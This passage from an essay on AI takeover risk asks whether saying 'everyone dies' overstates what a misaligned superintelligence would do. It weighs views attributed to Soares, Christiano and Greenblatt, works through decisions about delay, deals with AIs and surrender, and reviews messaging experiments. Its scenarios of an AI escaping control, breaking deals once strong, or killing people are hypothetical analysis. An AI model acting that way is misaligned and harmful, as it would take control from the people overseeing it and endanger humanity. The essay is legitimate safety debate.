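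One critic, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought the difference between "everyone dies" and "humans lose control" mattered a great deal, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that we would almost certainly all die. The critic argued that if this was false, saying it would be "deceptive rhetoric" that could frighten people into worrying more about AI than they otherwise would. The critic compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone.

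The critic was concerned that Soares cares most about the long-term future, and that predicting everyone's death happens to win over people who don't. The critic didn't accuse Soares of lying, but thought he should check the claim as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient. Soares had already confirmed that he didn't think about the question much.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. The futures he finds plausible involve death in the ordinary sense, with people's bodies destroyed, and he saw no need for a caveat about exotic exceptions such as aliens who restore the dead. He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that the many who say so would change their minds on reflection.

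In his exchange with Christiano about kindness, Soares said that most people he meets doubt an upload would really be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies while a backup of their brain sat in storage. But he was somewhat persuaded that never mentioning stored brains could mislead people, and he considered adding a footnote.

Soares is probably right about how most people would describe a brain in storage. The more important exception is a future in which people keep their bodies and a small share of resources, which Soares leaves out because he thinks it unlikely. So he is honest about his own view, but a listener can't tell from "everyone dies" that other people who take the danger of a takeover seriously disagree with him. One reader of his post had assumed that nearly everyone in the field put the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI above 90%. After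 seeing the comments, the reader no longer knew what people meant by "P(doom)".

People can't weigh the galaxies against their families' lives without an accurate account of what would happen to their families, even if they would care more about the galaxies on reflection.

### Does the stronger claim help?

Christiano's objection is practical. He thinks that raising the estimated chance of death after a takeover from 50% to 100% adds little to the case for preventing one, and that it draws campaigners into arguments where they look unreasonable. He considers a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable. Suppose a takeover is 10% likely and "billions" means two billion. The expected number of deaths is then 20 million at the bottom of his range, roughly the death toll of the First World War, and 180 million at the top.

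Soares replied that he doesn't try to make newcomers as pessimistic as he is. In a half-hour talk, he usually tries to convince people that there is more than a 5% chance of existential catastrophe within 20 years. That claim is much easier to defend than the title of the book he published two years later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Greenblatt goes further than Christiano in playing down the difference. In his notes for Redwood Research, he writes that for most people it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity on average, or whether its chance of causing extinction is 10% or 90%. He originally wrote the notes to explain why his estimates were much higher than someone else's.

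Correcting the claim that "everyone dies" can sound like reassurance. Online in 2025, a defender of the book responded to a comment by Shlegeris by complaining about people who answer "it'll kill everyone" by saying that AI would merely take nearly everything and keep a token population, as if that answered the worry. The defender said that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen to become today's dogs. Another participant replied that Shlegeris had only been correcting a weak argument and considers such a future very bad.

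"Humans lose control" can also mislead. Someone who hears only that phrase might picture software that gives people orders, but Christiano thinks a takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions. "A takeover could kill billions of people and might kill everyone" would be consistent with his view, Greenblatt's and Soares's, and it is almost as alarming as "everyone dies."

### Decisions that could change

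Greenblatt is right that the largest decision, whether to try to prevent a takeover, doesn't depend on how many people would survive one, but some other decisions do.

The clearest is how long to delay superintelligence. Imagine someone who cares only about people now alive and hopes that a well-aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and disease. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. If a superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay loses 0.75% of the people now alive. Let *r* be the amount by which that delay lowers the chance of a takeover, and *d* the average share of people a takeover would kill. The delay saves more lives than it loses if:

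r × d > 0.75%

| Average share of people killed in a takeover | Reduction in the chance of takeover that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.5 percentage points |
| 5% | 15 percentage points |

These thresholds are too high, because no superintelligence would save everyone starting on its first day, and a misaligned one might save nobody. But the required reduction is 20 times larger in the last row than in the first. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, *d* hardly matters, because a takeover loses nearly all of the reachable universe whether or not people survive, and a year's delay loses almost none of it. So whether "everyone dies" is true matters most to the decisions of people who care mainly about their families, the same people the critic thought the slogan might mislead.

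Deals with AIs are harder to judge. Suppose an offer to today's systems would lower the chance of a takeover from 20% to 15%. If a takeover would kill everyone, the offer saves 415 million lives on average. If it would kill half of humanity, the offer saves about 208 million. Expecting everyone to die doubles the value of a deal that works. But one reason to expect extinction is that an AI would have no concern for people and no sense of honour, and such an AI would probably break the deal once it was strong enough. Someone who expects extinction because AIs will be impatient could be more hopeful about deals, since Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs are more likely to accept them.

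A government losing to an AI would have to choose between fighting and surrendering. If the AI was going to kill everyone, the government would lose nothing by fighting to the end. If the AI would spare a defeated population, surrender might save billions of lives, and resistance might give the AI a reason to kill. A government that wrongly expected extinction could therefore cause avoidable deaths by resisting, and one that wrongly expected the AI to spare its people could give up its last chance to win by surrendering.

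People could also prepare for a takeover. Food stores and protection against pandemics would be useless against an AI that boiled the oceans, but they could save many people if the AI stopped killing once it had won. Developers might try to ensure that even an AI that escaped their control would leave people alone. If Soares is right that this is almost as hard as complete alignment, the effort should go into complete alignment. On Greenblatt's estimates, partial success looks more achievable and more worth pursuing. But a clumsy attempt could lead the AI to keep people alive in conditions they hated.

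### Can anyone test the claim?

Khlaaf wants claims that evidence could disprove, so that science doesn't turn into religious argument. In the same Scripps News story, Xing accepts loose talk about unfathomable machines in casual conversation or debate, but thinks laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

One reply is that people can predict an outcome without predicting how it will happen. A beginner who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But that confidence comes from the huge number of games people have already lost to chess programs, and there is no such record for superintelligence. The comparison also supports a prediction of takeover better than a prediction of extinction, because people can't learn from a chess game how the winner will treat the loser afterwards.

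Researchers can test parts of the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. They can measure whether a model's concern for people survives further training, and whether the model gives up small gains to spare someone. If both held as models became more capable, in tests the models couldn't recognise as tests, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident. But they doubt that present behaviour reveals much about a superintelligence, which leaves them few ways to discover that they are wrong.

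The best reply is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), named for this principle, takes issue with the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and with critics who said such claims sound closer to religion than research. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, for example, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to ignore the question until an experiment could settle it.

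This answers Khlaaf's objection if the claim is that AI might kill everyone. It doesn't support the claim that AI almost certainly would, because a danger can be worth taking seriously without being likely. But a prediction that people would survive a takeover is just as hard to test, so the objection is no reason to feel safe.

### How the public responds

Campaigners who talk about extinction hope to move the public, but experiments so far suggest that other dangers move people more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest, although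 people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then trigger the defences they use against reminders of their own death. They also think people find it hard to engage with a danger that nobody has experienced. Their discussion of nuclear weapons suggests that this unfamiliarity is the bigger obstacle. The 1983 film *The Day After* showed mass death and still affected public opinion, which they attribute to memories of Hiroshima and of the cities bombed in the Second World War.

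The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-scoring theme might persuade some people. But Social Change Lab found a similar result in a 2026 randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one of 11 harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Perhaps people found the danger easier to believe once they could picture how it might happen. If so, campaigners have a practical reason to supply the details that Khlaaf says are missing.

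Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, showing participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, present harms worried participants much more than catastrophe did.

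A longer argument can have more effect than a headline, at least on people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Greg Kestin of Harvard, compares the views of 89 people before and after Soares spoke at Harvard about the book in March 2026. He talked for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35. The audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them.

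The event had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show whether the audience left believing that everyone would die.

None of these experiments directly compared "everyone dies" with "humans lose control", so they can't show which works better. Meanwhile, campaigners are emphasizing death. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the British group ControlAI has worked with YouTube creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 combined. The creators' existing audiences may explain most of that, and a view doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. The group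 has had clearer success with politicians, persuading more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.
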